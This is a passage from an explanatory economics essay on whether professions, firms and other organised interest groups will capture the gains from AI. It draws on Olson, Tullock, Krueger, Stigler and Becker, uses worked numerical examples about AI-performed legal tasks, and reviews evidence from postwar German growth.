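# Will entrenched interest groups capture the gains from AI-driven growth?

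## What it means to capture a gain

Artificial intelligence lowers the cost of many kinds of work, such as checking contracts, writing software and answering customers' questions. The savings may go to the firms that build AI models and supply the chips, to the companies and professions that already did the work, to new firms, to customers through lower prices, or to the state through taxes. Both markets and politics affect the split. An interest group, meaning people or firms with a shared stake who act together to influence policy, can win laws that steer gains its way. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that stable countries accumulate such groups and grow more slowly because of them. Whether entrenched groups will capture the gains from AI is a question in that tradition, but people use "capture" to mean several different things.

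### The terms

Surplus is the value a good or service creates above the cost of the resources used to make it. If a baker spends 2 dollars on flour, heat and labour to make a loaf that a customer values at 5 dollars, the loaf creates a surplus of 3 dollars. The price determines how the buyer and seller split it. At a price of 3 dollars, the baker gets 1 dollar of the surplus and the customer gets 2. The customer's share is called consumer surplus.

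The English economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), explained consumer surplus with tea. His buyer would take one pound a year at 20 shillings, a second if the price fell to 14, a third at 10, and so on down to a seventh at 2. At a price of 2 shillings, the buyer takes seven pounds and pays 14 shillings for tea worth at least 59 to him, a surplus of at least 45 shillings. Marshall also warned that nobody can say accurately how much people would buy at prices far from those they are used to. That warning applies to AI, which may cut a price by nine tenths.

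Economists define rent as income above what is needed to keep a person, firm or asset in its present use. In the example from Econlib's encyclopedia entry on the subject, a worker who earns 150,000 dollars but would stay in the job for 130,000 collects 20,000 in rent. Rent-seeking is spending resources to obtain or keep a rent, usually through law or politics, without adding to output. A steel company that spends a million dollars lobbying for limits on imported steel is rent-seeking, but a worker who asks for a raise is not, because the employer is free to refuse. The lobbying may be worth the money to the company, but it takes up the time of people who could have made something, and it only transfers money from steel users.

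An incumbent is a firm, profession or owner that already held a position in a market before AI entered it, such as a law firm that has handled one bank's contracts for twenty years. An entrant is new to the market, such as a start-up that offers to draft the same contracts with AI. The public means people as customers, taxpayers and citizens. A family gains as part of the public when it pays less for a will, or when a tax on AI helps pay for the local school.

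### One saving, four divisions

Suppose clients buy a million routine legal tasks a year, such as checks of standard leases, and each costs 100 dollars to do and sells for 100 dollars. An AI system then does the same work equally well for 10 dollars a task. If clients still buy a million tasks, the saving is 90 million dollars a year.

With free entry, any firm can use the system. A firm that charges 50 loses its clients to one that charges 40, and firms keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 10. Clients gain the whole 90 million.

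Now suppose a single company owns the only model that can do the work. Clients can still have a lease checked the old way for 100 dollars, so the price has to be lower than that to get them to switch. The company sets its fees so that a task sells for 90 dollars. It gains 80 million dollars and clients gain 10 million.

In a third arrangement anyone can use the system, but the law requires a licensed reviewer to sign off each task. The reviewer charges 60 dollars for time that would earn 20 elsewhere, and the task sells at 70. Clients gain 30 million, reviewers gain 40 million in rent, and 20 million goes on real resources, in the form of the reviewers' time. The review would be worth its cost if it caught mistakes that would have cost clients more than 20 dollars a task, but in this example it is assumed to catch none.

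In the final case, the market keeps free entry and the government adds a tax of 30 dollars a task. The price is 40 dollars, clients gain 60 million and the treasury collects 30 million. If the government spends the money on things people value, the public ends up with all 90 million, though the people who benefit from the spending may not be the clients who needed leases checked.

| Millions of dollars a year | Free entry | Sole supplier | Mandatory review | Tax |
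|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a task (dollars) | 10 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Clients | 90 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Model supplier | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewers | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Treasury | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Resources used in review | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

In practice, clients have had trouble finding out where the savings from AI go. A law firm knows how long a job took and the client usually does not, so a firm that still charges 100 for work that now costs 10 can keep the full 90 until a client notices or a rival undercuts it. In the 2025 survey reported in Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms*, only 7% of in-house legal staff saw lower total costs from their outside firms' use of AI, and 59% did not know whether those firms used it on their matters. By September 2026, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi were asking their outside lawyers why faster work had not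 meant smaller bills, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026).

Firms dispute this. In *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients* (2026), two Norton Rose Fulbright officials told Bloomberg Government that a firm billing by the hour passes on whatever time AI saves. That is true as long as the hourly rate stays the same. In October, Pasternak reported in *New Research* (2026) that a survey of 300 in-house professionals had found law firms were passing savings along. Everlaw, which published the survey, sells AI software to lawyers, which is a reason to discount the finding somewhat, but it is plausible now that some of the largest clients have begun to ask for savings.

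The columns of the table are roles, and one person can fill several. A client who buys one task a year and owns a millionth of the sole supplier's shares saves 10 dollars on the task and receives 80 in profit. The total of 90 is the same as under free entry. Few households own shares in proportion to what they buy, so for most people the two columns differ a great deal. A licensed reviewer who signs off 1,000 tasks a year may also have one lease of their own to check. The review rule costs this person 60 dollars as a customer and brings in 40,000 as a licence holder, so they could support it without being greedy or confused.

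### Gains that never arise

All four divisions share out the same 90 million because the example fixes the number of tasks. In practice the price also affects how many tasks people buy. Suppose clients have another 500,000 leases that they leave unchecked at 100 dollars because a check is worth less than that to them, and suppose the values are spread evenly from 10 dollars to 100. At a price of 10 they have all of these checked, adding 22.5 million dollars of surplus. At the sole supplier's price of 90 they order only about 56,000 of the extra checks, which add less than 5 million, so nearly 18 million dollars of possible surplus is lost. The tax also loses about 2.5 million, because the price under it is 40 and some checks are worth less than that. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a whole economy in which a monopoly in AI likewise lowers output compared with competition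 and turns part of the surplus into profit.

A group can also stop a gain outright. Suppose 15 of the 100 dollars that a lawyer used to charge for a lease check was rent, so that the lawyer would have done the work for 85. The profession persuades the legislature to forbid AI in lease checks, and the price stays at 100. Lawyers keep 15 million dollars a year in rent, and clients forgo 90 million in savings. The difference of 75 million goes to no one, because it is the extra cost of having lawyers do by hand what a machine could do. Clients could in principle pay the profession 20 million a year to drop the ban and still be 70 million better off. Such bargains are rare, partly because a million clients would have to organise the payment and partly because the lawyers could not be sure that it would continue.

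Unlike a transferred gain, a blocked gain never appears in anyone's income, so its size has to be estimated with a model of what would have happened otherwise. *Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997) uses such a model to explain why poor countries are poor. In each industry, a coalition of workers or other suppliers holds the sole right to sell its services to firms using a particular production process, so firms use inferior technology and use it inefficiently. Removing this arrangement could raise output roughly threefold with no more inputs, whereas earlier studies of monopoly had put the loss at a few percent of output at most. The gap between those figures depends on the model's assumptions, and threefold is an estimate for economies far behind the technological frontier. Still, the result shows that measuring only transfers can miss most of the loss.

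Many real proposals fall between transferring a gain and blocking it. An April 2026 essay on Econlib discusses German tax consultants, who depend on a complicated tax code for their living. AI that can work through the code cheaply would remove much of the demand for their services, and with it the money they spend lobbying against a simpler code. The essay predicts that they will first lobby for a rule making AI-prepared tax returns invalid until a certified human stamps them. A cheap stamp would turn part of the saving into income for the consultants, while a stamp that was expensive or slow enough would leave taxpayers no reason to use the AI.

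### Rents that reward and rents that obstruct

The sole supplier and the licensed reviewers both collect rents, but most economists would treat them differently. Gordon Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005) separates good rents from bad rent-seeking. An innovator earns a good rent by offering something new, even when this ruins the owners of older capital, while a lobbyist obtains a special privilege that leaves society poorer. Good rents drive growth in the theory for which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 economics prize. As the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) describes it, a firm that invents a better product can charge more than its costs until another firm invents something better still and takes the market. Firms fund research because they expect that temporary profit. In the legal example, the supplier's 80 million may be the reason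 the model exists, whereas without the reviewers' 40 million the model would still exist, at a lower price.

When a rent depends on a legal barrier, people compete to get it, and this competition tends to waste more than the rent transfers. Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), the paper that gave rent-seeking its name, studied import licences. Where officials allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build capacity they did not need. Where officials used their own judgement, firms spent money on trips to the capital, bribes and jobs for officials' relatives. In Krueger's model, people leave farming to seek licences until the average return from doing so equals the farm wage. The total rent then equals the farm wages these people gave up, so the country loses output worth about as much as the whole rent. Krueger estimated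 rents at 7.3% of national income in India in 1964, and rents from import licences alone at about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968.

In the legal example, this changes the table. If people can compete freely for reviewers' licences, and a typical candidate could earn 80,000 dollars a year elsewhere, candidates would spend about 500 working years on courses, examinations and lobbying to get the 40 million in rent. The reviewers as a group would be no better off, and 60 million of the saving, instead of 20 million, would go on resources.

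How far this happens in rich democracies is uncertain. Tullock thought that actual spending on rent-seeking there was fairly small, and found this puzzling. He explained it partly by arguing that groups have to disguise their privileges from voters, which is expensive. For example, a plain levy of 40 dollars a task, paid straight to lawyers, would give them the same rent as the review rule and let the task sell at 50 dollars instead of 70. But a legislature could not easily defend the levy, while it can defend a review requirement as protection for clients.

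That defence is sometimes correct, which is one reason the line between reward and obstruction is hard to draw in practice. The licence may keep out incompetent reviewers, and the 20 dollars of reading may be worth having. Taxi regulation raises the same question. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report describes a view popular among economists, that cab owners obtained limits on entry in the name of quality and that the first generation of owners received the windfall. Later owners who paid the full market price for their permits earn no special return, but they defend the limit because they would lose a great deal if it were removed.

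Patents are harder still to classify, because a patent is a legal barrier meant to reward innovation. Tullock, who favoured patents, gives the example of an invention worth a million dollars. Company A spends a million and wins the patent, while companies B and C each spend 800,000 on largely the same experiments and get nothing. The waste looks much like that of a race for import licences, but Tullock declined to call it rent-seeking, because this competition also produces inventions and no one knows how to organise it better.

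A rent can also begin as a reward and later become an obstruction. In *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine give the example of the steam engine. James Watt and his business partner, the industrialist Matthew Boulton, secured an Act of Parliament that extended Watt's patent to 1800, over the objections of Edmund Burke. In the 1790s they took the maker of a rival engine, Hornblower's, to court. Boldrin and Levine judge that engine superior to Watt's. The extension came after Watt's invention, so it cannot have prompted it. But it may have persuaded Boulton to fund manufacture, so how we judge the extension still depends on what he would have done without it.

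The same difficulty arises with AI. Suppose the sole supplier in the legal example spent 240 million dollars training its model and expects rivals to catch up in three years. Earning 80 million a year until then would only repay the training cost, without interest, and no one would have built the model for less. But once the model exists, the supplier would keep running it at any price above 10 dollars a task, so the entire 80 million a year is rent by definition. A government that looked only at the current year could take it all and the supplier would still run the model, but the next model might not get built.

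An outsider seldom knows the 240 million or the three years. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a model of a country that buys its AI from abroad, assumes a rent of about an eighth of output but acknowledges that no one can observe it directly. Governments would have to tax it through proxies such as revenue or licence fees, and the companies' accountants would dispute how much was ordinary profit. A single machine can earn both rent and ordinary profit. Competition may push the price of a robot's metal and motors down to cost while its software earns a rent, and a tax on robots as hardware would then miss the rent.

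## Why small groups can out-organise the public

The mandatory review in the legal example costs clients 60 million dollars a year and brings reviewers 40 million. If each reviewer signs off 1,000 tasks, about 1,000 people gain from the rule and up to a million lose. The rule would easily fail in a vote among everyone it affects, yet legislatures pass rules like it. The best-known explanation, from Mancur Olson, is that people who want the same thing still have to organise to get it, which is much harder for a million people than for a thousand.

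### Olson's logic

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a shared interest does not necessarily turn into political pressure. Earlier political scientists had expected it to do so more or less by itself. Arthur Bentley, an American pioneer of the study of pressure groups, wrote in 1908 about city rules that required wide tyres on heavy wagons to protect the pavements. He thought the campaign for such rules was bound to beat the hauliers in the end because its leaders represented the mass of taxpayers (McLean 1998, *Good government*). By Olson's argument, the campaign could still fail even if every taxpayer were rational and wanted the rule.

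A favourable law benefits everyone in the group, including members who did nothing to get it. A farmer who pays no dues to the farm lobby still sells at the price that the lobby's tariff supports. In a large group, one member's dues are also too small to decide whether the law passes. A farmer who cares about money will therefore not pay dues and hope that others do, which economists call free-riding. The others reason in the same way, so the lobby may never form, although all of them would be better off with it.

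Suppose a proposed rule would give each of 100 firms 1 million dollars and cost each of 100 million people 2 dollars. The firms would gain 100 million dollars in total, and the public would lose 200 million. Few people would spend an evening learning about a rule that costs them 2 dollars, and one letter to a legislator from someone who did would change nothing.

Now suppose that every 100,000 dollars of lobbying raises the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point, which is worth 1 million dollars to the firms together. If two firms shared that gain, each would get 500,000 dollars, so either would pay for the lobbying alone. With ten firms, each would get 100,000 dollars and would just break even if it paid alone. With 100 firms, each would get 10,000 dollars, and none would pay alone. Opponents who spent 100,000 dollars to lower the chance by a point would save the public 2 million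 dollars, or 2 cents a person.

The hundred firms also have a free-rider problem, but they can solve it. They can meet in one hotel, agree to pay 50,000 dollars each towards a 5 million dollar campaign, and see who has not paid. Olson's dictionary entry *Collective Action* (2008) explains that bargaining works in small groups because one member's refusal visibly affects the others, so each has a reason to strike a deal. The public could raise the same 5 million at 5 cents a head, but collecting each contribution would cost more than 5 cents, and nobody would notice if one were missing.

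Firms in a real industry differ in size, which makes it easier still for them to organise. A firm that stands to get 40% of the gain earns $400,000 from each $100,000 it spends, so it will lobby whether or not the others contribute. The smaller firms then free-ride on the largest. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small and also saw it in military alliances. The large firm still lobbies less than the industry as a whole would like, because it ignores the 60% of the benefit that goes to its rivals.

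Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders cannot have, or punish people who stay out. Olson called these rewards and penalties selective incentives. Unions have used the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of the job. American farm organisations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, referrals and insurance. On this account, a big organisation's lobbying power is a by-product of some other service. Britain's Consumers' Association had about a million members in 1998, by McLean's count, while 45 million other consumers had not joined. Most members had joined to get its magazine, *Which?*, but more people consulted it in libraries before buying a washing machine than subscribed to it.

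Established groups have better ways than newcomers to make people contribute to a common cause. The unemployed have no workplace to picket, and people who want to enter a closed profession have no association that could expel them. Olson concluded that collective action has, on the whole, a "strong anti-egalitarian and pro-establishment impact". The customers who would gain from cheap AI lease checks are as scattered as car buyers, and some of the firms that would sell the checks do not exist yet.

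Later research has qualified this picture. People contribute to common causes more often than Olson expected, in experiments and in real organisations, partly because wealthy patrons and energetic founders supply the money and effort needed to start a group. Firms, meanwhile, free-ride more than textbooks assume. In *Collective Action and the Mobilization of Institutions*, Lowery, Gray and colleagues (2004) measured what share of the firms and local governments in seven sectors had registered to lobby in each American state in 1997. Comparing the same sector across states with more or fewer firms, they found strong evidence that these institutions free-ride too. They concluded that free-riding alone cannot explain why business dominates the lobbying registers.

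Business may dominate anyway, partly because a company can lobby for a clause that benefits only itself, such as an exemption or a contract, so it has nobody to free-ride on. Households almost never have a clause of their own worth lobbying for. Nearly 59% of the organisations registered in those sectors were single institutions rather than associations or membership groups.

### From one lobby to a national slowdown

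In *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, Olson turned this logic into a theory of why rich countries slow down. Organising a group takes able leaders, favourable circumstances and time, so countries that stay stable for longer end up with more organised groups. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists this as the second of Olson's nine implications. One group's success also encourages others to organise. In Econlib's example, tyre makers organise for limits on imported tyres after seeing steel producers win limits on imported steel.

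Most such groups are distributional coalitions, Olson's term for interest groups that work to enlarge their members' share of income rather than total income. Their members' small share of national income explains this behaviour. If they earn 1% of it, they bear about 1% of any loss their policy causes, so they gain from a policy that brings them 1 million dollars as long as it costs the country less than 100 million. An encompassing organisation is so large that its members bear much of any loss it causes. If they earn a third of national income, the same policy leaves them worse off once the loss passes 3 million.

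Olson later applied this idea to rulers. McLean contrasts a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a bandit who settles down and taxes the same villages every year. The settled bandit leaves the peasants something to plant because he has an encompassing interest in the harvest. Broad federations of unions and employers seemed to play a similar role in Germany and Sweden in the 1960s. Unions restrained wage claims, employers restrained profits, and both benefited from the growth and the welfare state that followed.

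Distributional coalitions slow the use of new technology. They have to get many members to agree before they can change a rule, and they have what Olson called "crowded agendas and bargaining tables". One law firm could adopt an AI system in a month, but to revise its code of practice, a national association has to consult committees, hear objections from members who will lose work, and vote. Coalitions also tend to fix prices, which then stay the same when costs fall. If a profession's fee schedule sets the price of a lease check at 100 dollars and AI cuts the cost to 10, every outsider has a reason to undercut the schedule, and the profession has to put its effort into keeping outsiders away.

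Interest groups also keep workers and capital in shrinking industries. Greenspun (2009), in *How Rich Countries Die*, saw the bailout of American carmakers as what Olson would have expected. Able people take jobs in lobbying, litigation and compliance, where they help divide income that others produce.

The theory implies that a country should grow faster after a war or revolution has destroyed its coalitions, which was how Olson explained the postwar booms in Germany and Japan. It also implies that stable countries should grow more slowly, but Kenworthy, in *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes?*, found no such pattern in twenty nations' growth since 1973. McLean thought Olson's book too deterministic. Governments have sometimes taken on entrenched groups without a defeat in war first. Robert Peel, a Conservative prime minister, repealed Britain's Corn Laws in 1846 against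 the opposition of landowners in his own party. In the 1980s, a Labour government in New Zealand attacked entrenched lobbies, including its own trade union allies.

### The cost of the fight

Olson's theory explains which groups will fight over a gain, and Tullock asked how much they will spend. In 1967 he argued that economists had underestimated the cost of monopolies and tariffs because they counted only the trades that high prices prevent. In the example of the 100 firms, the public loses 200 million dollars and the firms gain 100 million, so that method gives a loss of 100 million. If the firms use up their whole gain in winning and defending the rule, the loss is 200 million.

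In 1980 Tullock modelled the fight as a lottery. A number of equal rivals, n, compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent, as though every dollar bought one ticket. If a rival spends x and the others spend Y between them, it can expect to gain V·x/(x + Y) − x. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², so it keeps spending until V·Y/(x + Y)² falls to 1. Since the rivals are alike, Y equals (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

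x = (n − 1)V/n².

Total spending is n times this, or (n − 1)V/n. The table shows the result for a prize of 100 million dollars.

| Rivals | Each spends (millions) | All spend (millions) | Expected net gain of each (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Under the formula, two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it. This spending produces nothing, because it affects only who gets the prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites laboratory experiments in which players of such games often spent more than the formula predicts.

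AI enlarges the prize, V. A rule that decides who may sell automated legal advice was worth little when no one could automate it. In the formula, spending rises in proportion to the prize, so the same ten rivals spend four times as much on a prize four times as large. A larger prize also attracts more rivals. Suppose each rival must spend 1 million dollars on an office in the capital to enter the contest. With a prize of 100 million, ten rivals enter, and each one's expected gain just covers its office. With a prize of 400 million, twenty enter. They spend 380 million on the contest and 20 million on offices, which uses up the prize.

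The rivals in these examples want the same licence, but a group that wants a rule and a group that opposes it have different stakes. If their stakes are A and B respectively, the group that wants the rule has an A/(A + B) chance of winning. If the 100 firms and the public each acted as a single group, the firms would have 100 million dollars at stake and the public 200 million. The firms would spend about 22 million and the public about 44 million, and the firms would win one time in three.

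If no one organises the public, it lobbies about as much as a single person with 2 dollars to lose. The same formula then gives the firms a near-certain win for about 2 dollars of lobbying. That figure is unrealistic, since no lobbyist works for 2 dollars, but it illustrates how an organised group can win a very large prize with very little spending when the other side is not organised.

### Why political spending is so low

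Political spending is tiny compared with what governments hand out. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) estimates that candidates and parties raised about 3 billion dollars for the 2000 national elections, in a year when federal spending was 2 trillion. Defence firms and their staff gave 13.2 million, while the government spent 134 billion on defence procurement. The sugar industry gave 192,000 dollars in 1985 and kept a programme that moved more than 5 billion dollars from consumers to producers over five years. Two fifths of the 500 largest American companies did not have a political action committee, the legal channel for giving to candidates.

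Some of these comparisons exaggerate the puzzle. Most of the 134 billion dollars went to aircraft, ships and wages, and only the part above what suppliers needed to stay in business was rent. Campaign gifts are also a small part of political spending, since interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as their committees gave to candidates. Even so, lobbying came to about 3 billion dollars over 1997 and 1998, far below 90% of any plausible estimate of the prizes.

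Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most campaign money is not an investment. About 21 million Americans gave an average of 115 dollars each in 2000, which is too little to buy a subsidy. Total giving rises with income, as charity does, and not with the size of government. They also reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions change legislators' votes. In three cases out of four, the effect was statistically insignificant or went in the opposite direction from the one expected. In their own data on the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, the effect disappeared once they compared each legislator only with his or her own record over time. They conclude that interest groups have little leverage, and so give little, because candidates can raise money from millions of small donors.

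This is good evidence about recorded votes on well-known bills, but weaker evidence about the wording of a clause or the decision to leave a bill in committee, which studies of recorded votes cannot detect. The sugar programme cost each American about 4 dollars a year, much like the rule in the example above, and spending on the fight over it was correspondingly low. Free-riding also holds spending down, since a firm in a large industry considers only its own share of the gain. Low spending may therefore mean that money buys little influence, or that influence is cheap when no one is spending on the other side. The evidence does not settle which, and the two have different implications for the public.

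Krueger's work suggests that some of the missing money is spent in ways nobody counts. Firms competing for import licences built the surplus factories already mentioned and located in the capital to be near officials. Importers stayed in business at an inefficiently small size because each applicant got a share of the licences. People sought extra education to qualify for government jobs that came with bribes. A campaign-finance register would record none of this, and Krueger noted that most people who do these things do not think of themselves as rent seekers.

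These American figures also predate super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates.

### Regulation as a traded good

Tullock and Krueger described the waste in a contest but said little about the politicians who award the prize. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. The state's power is worth buying because the state can compel people and companies cannot. Parties need votes and money, and industries can supply both. Compact groups of producers organise better than consumers, so they usually buy the regulation, an argument ProMarket (2021) traces to Olson. Stigler wrote that an industry as a rule obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

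Stigler wrote that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about 5 billion dollars a year, when a cash subsidy of 2.5 billion would have pleased oil refiners as much. He argued that refiners wanted quotas because new refineries would have claimed a share of the cash. Industries therefore prefer to control entry, and Stigler observed that the board regulating American airlines had not let in any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries also try to hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine, and to encourage complements, as airlines did by supporting subsidies for airports.

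AI can substitute for many kinds of professional work, much as trucks substituted for railways in a case Stigler studied. When trucks began to take freight from the railways in the 1920s and 1930s, states set weight limits on them. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. The first two patterns are consistent with interest groups competing to shape the limits, and the third with states protecting their roads.

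Stigler's evidence on professional licensing is weaker. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler admitted that the results were not robust. The result for vets is still relevant to AI. Vets were the only profession in the sample with a well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, so organised customers seem to have delayed licensing.

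Critics have long thought the famous line too strong, and a later ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, an economist at Chicago like Stigler, offered a version in which politicians never give an industry everything it wants. They raise its profits until further increases would lose them more support from customers than they gain from producers. The resulting price falls between the competitive price and the monopoly price, and when costs change, politicians split the gain or loss between producers and customers. Peltzman has since granted that some regulation benefits the public while hurting small competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two of the examples: the US requirement to prove that drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small innovators,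 and the banking rules of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed.

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, was more optimistic about competition among groups. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) starts from the fact that taxes and subsidies destroy some value as they move it. Suppose a group wants 100 million dollars. If the transfer costs taxpayers 110 million, they have only a little more reason to resist than the group has to push. If it costs them 200 million, they have twice as much reason as the group. As a policy becomes more wasteful, the group that benefits gets less for each dollar taxpayers lose and pushes less hard, while taxpayers resist harder. The most wasteful policies should therefore tend to lose to cheaper ways of making the same transfer.

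Becker's argument depends on the payers being able to push back, which Olson doubted. It also assumes that a group wants its money in the least wasteful form. *Inefficient Redistribution* questions this using the example of farming. Unlike a lump sum, a price subsidy keeps people in farming and attracts new ones, which preserves farmers' numbers and so their power to get future subsidies. Stigler's refiners wanted to keep newcomers out, but these farmers accept them for their votes. A profession threatened by AI could do either, keeping newcomers out if its influence comes mainly from money or accepting them if it comes mainly from numbers. In both cases it would turn down a cash buy-out that would leave everyone richer.

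### Bootleggers and Baptists

These theories mostly leave out people who support a rule because they believe in it. The economist Bruce Yandle added them in 1983, using the example of laws banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists backed such laws because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers gave them money or quiet support.

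A legislature can hardly defend simply paying lawyers, and an alliance of this kind is one way to avoid that problem. The Econlib essay on German tax consultants predicts that they will defend the human stamp by citing data privacy, liability, tax justice or algorithmic bias. Some people who raise these concerns will be sincere, and some of the concerns will be correct, since an AI system may well leak a client's records or misread an unusual lease. The bootlegger's profit is not evidence against the Baptist's argument, so a legislator who rejected every rule that somebody profits from would reject good rules along with bad ones.

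The details of a rule are a better guide to whom it protects than the motives of its supporters. To ensure accurate lease checks, a legislature could set an accuracy test open to any provider, human or machine. Requiring a licensed lawyer's signature, however accurate the machine or careless the lawyer, goes further than necessary, and the unnecessary part protects lawyers. Fixed costs can protect large firms in a similar way. A rule that costs every provider $5 million a year takes 0.05% of the revenue of a firm that earns $10 billion, but 25% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Large firms can sincerely support such a rule while recognising that it burdens their smaller rivals more.

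### When a large new surplus appears

Suppose AI could save customers 10 billion dollars a year in a field where a licensed profession now does the work. On Olson's theory, the profession starts with an advantage because it already has an association, a newsletter and a way to collect dues. The companies that sell the AI are few, so they can organise quickly too. Customers are not organised. They benefit when the AI companies argue for opening the market, but they lose that ally when the question becomes how much those companies may charge.

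Lobbying is expensive when both sides are concentrated groups. If each had the whole 10 billion at stake for a single year, Tullock's formula predicts that each would spend 2.5 billion. Past experience suggests a much smaller figure, but spending should still rise sharply, most of all where the profession and the AI suppliers want opposite rules. Where they want the same rule, or where only customers stand to lose, spending should be low and the public may not hear about the lobbying.

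The theories predict different outcomes. Stigler's approach suggests that the profession will ask for control over who may practise and for limits on AI substitutes. In Peltzman's model, a politician would grant part of this but also give customers something, perhaps by requiring human review but exempting small cases. Becker's argument implies that an outright ban becomes harder to sustain as AI gets cheaper, because customers lose more for each dollar the ban protects.

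For that to happen, customers have to feel the loss and be able to act on it. A household that overpays 90 dollars for one lease check will not start a campaign, but a bank that overpays the same amount on 50,000 checks loses 4.5 million dollars and already employs lobbyists. So we should expect professions to lose their protected income sooner where they sell to large companies than where they sell to households, which fits Stigler's finding about vets and farmers.

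A profession whose income falls will also have less to spend on lobbying, as with the German tax consultants. But the timing is bad for customers, because the profession is richest and best organised when the technology arrives. According to the Econlib essay, it will spend heavily on lobbying before its income falls.

AI may also make it easier for the public to organise. Stigler wrote that weak preferences have little influence in politics partly because it is hard for citizens to get information and express their views, and that this bias would shrink if either became easier. An AI assistant could read every proposed rule, find one that will cost its user 2 dollars, and draft an objection for a few cents. It could also add up a thousand such rules, which together might cost a household 2,000 dollars a year even though none is worth an evening's attention on its own.

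Making letters easier to write does not remove free-riding, however. A household's letter is worth 2 dollars multiplied by the chance that it changes the result, and among 100 million people that chance is close to zero. Companies also get the same AI tools. In Tullock's contest, if the cost of persuasion falls by the same proportion for both sides, each side's chance of winning stays the same. The public gains only if AI helps households more than companies, which is possible because companies already had lobbyists and households had none. Legislators may also learn to ignore messages that take no effort to send.

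Olson's by-product idea suggests a more promising route. People joined the Consumers' Association for its magazine, and their subscriptions also funded its lobbying. In the same way, people could subscribe to an AI assistant because it finds them a cheaper mortgage, and their subscriptions could also pay for it to argue on behalf of all borrowers. Whoever runs the assistant would then speak for millions of people who never had to organise. If an AI company runs it, that company will have its own preferences about which rules to oppose on their behalf.

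## What the evidence says about interest groups and growth

Olson's theory predicts that a country's economic growth slows as its interest groups accumulate. If that is right, AI has arrived at a bad time in long-stable countries such as Britain and the United States, where professions and industries have had generations to organise. Economists and political scientists have tested the prediction since the 1980s, first on whole countries and American states and later on individual firms, where the evidence is more convincing.

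### Germany, Japan and Britain

Olson's most famous evidence was that West Germany and Japan grew much faster after the Second World War than Britain did. He thought the war had destroyed interest groups in West Germany and Japan, while Britain's came out of it more powerful than ever. Heckelman (2007) explains in *Explaining the Rain* that, under this theory, upheaval does not always help growth. Constant instability opens new ways to seek rents, so growth should be fastest after a recent upheaval that people expect to be followed by long stability.

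*Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) tests the German half of this story. West German output grew by nearly 8% a year between 1950 and 1959, faster than anywhere else in Europe. The paper attributes most of West Germany's growth lead over Britain to how far German output had fallen at the end of the war. Productivity in the table is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

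| | West Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 1948, compared with before the war | 36% lower | 13% higher |
| Coal output in 1947, compared with 1938 | 48% lower | 13% lower |
| Productivity, 1944 to 1946 | fell 69% | fell 12% |

From mid-1944, Allied bombers concentrated on power supplies, synthetic fuel plants and railways, and within a year output in what became West Germany fell by about two thirds. Most of the factories survived. Industrial capacity in 1948 was still 13% above its 1936 level, but the plants lacked coal and materials. Once supplies returned, the plants could produce far more with little new investment. In 1950 output per head was still 30 to 40% below its 1941 level, which left much room for recovery. By the 1960s German productivity was growing at about the British rate of 2% a year or less. Under Olson's theory, new coalitions would explain the slowdown, but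 ten years is little time for them to form.

Eichengreen and Ritschl also doubt that the war destroyed the coalitions. In the 1930s the Nazi government gave industry and professional bodies legal power to control entry and set prices, in fields from banking and transport to pharmacies and the traditional crafts. Much of this framework outlived the regime. Collective bargaining and co-determination, which gives employees a say in running their firm, soon returned. Eichengreen and Ritschl argue that the stability of these arrangements helped the recovery. This is harder to prove than the size of the collapse, because Germany also suffered a deep shock after 1918 and recovered badly, and the two periods differed in many ways besides labour law.

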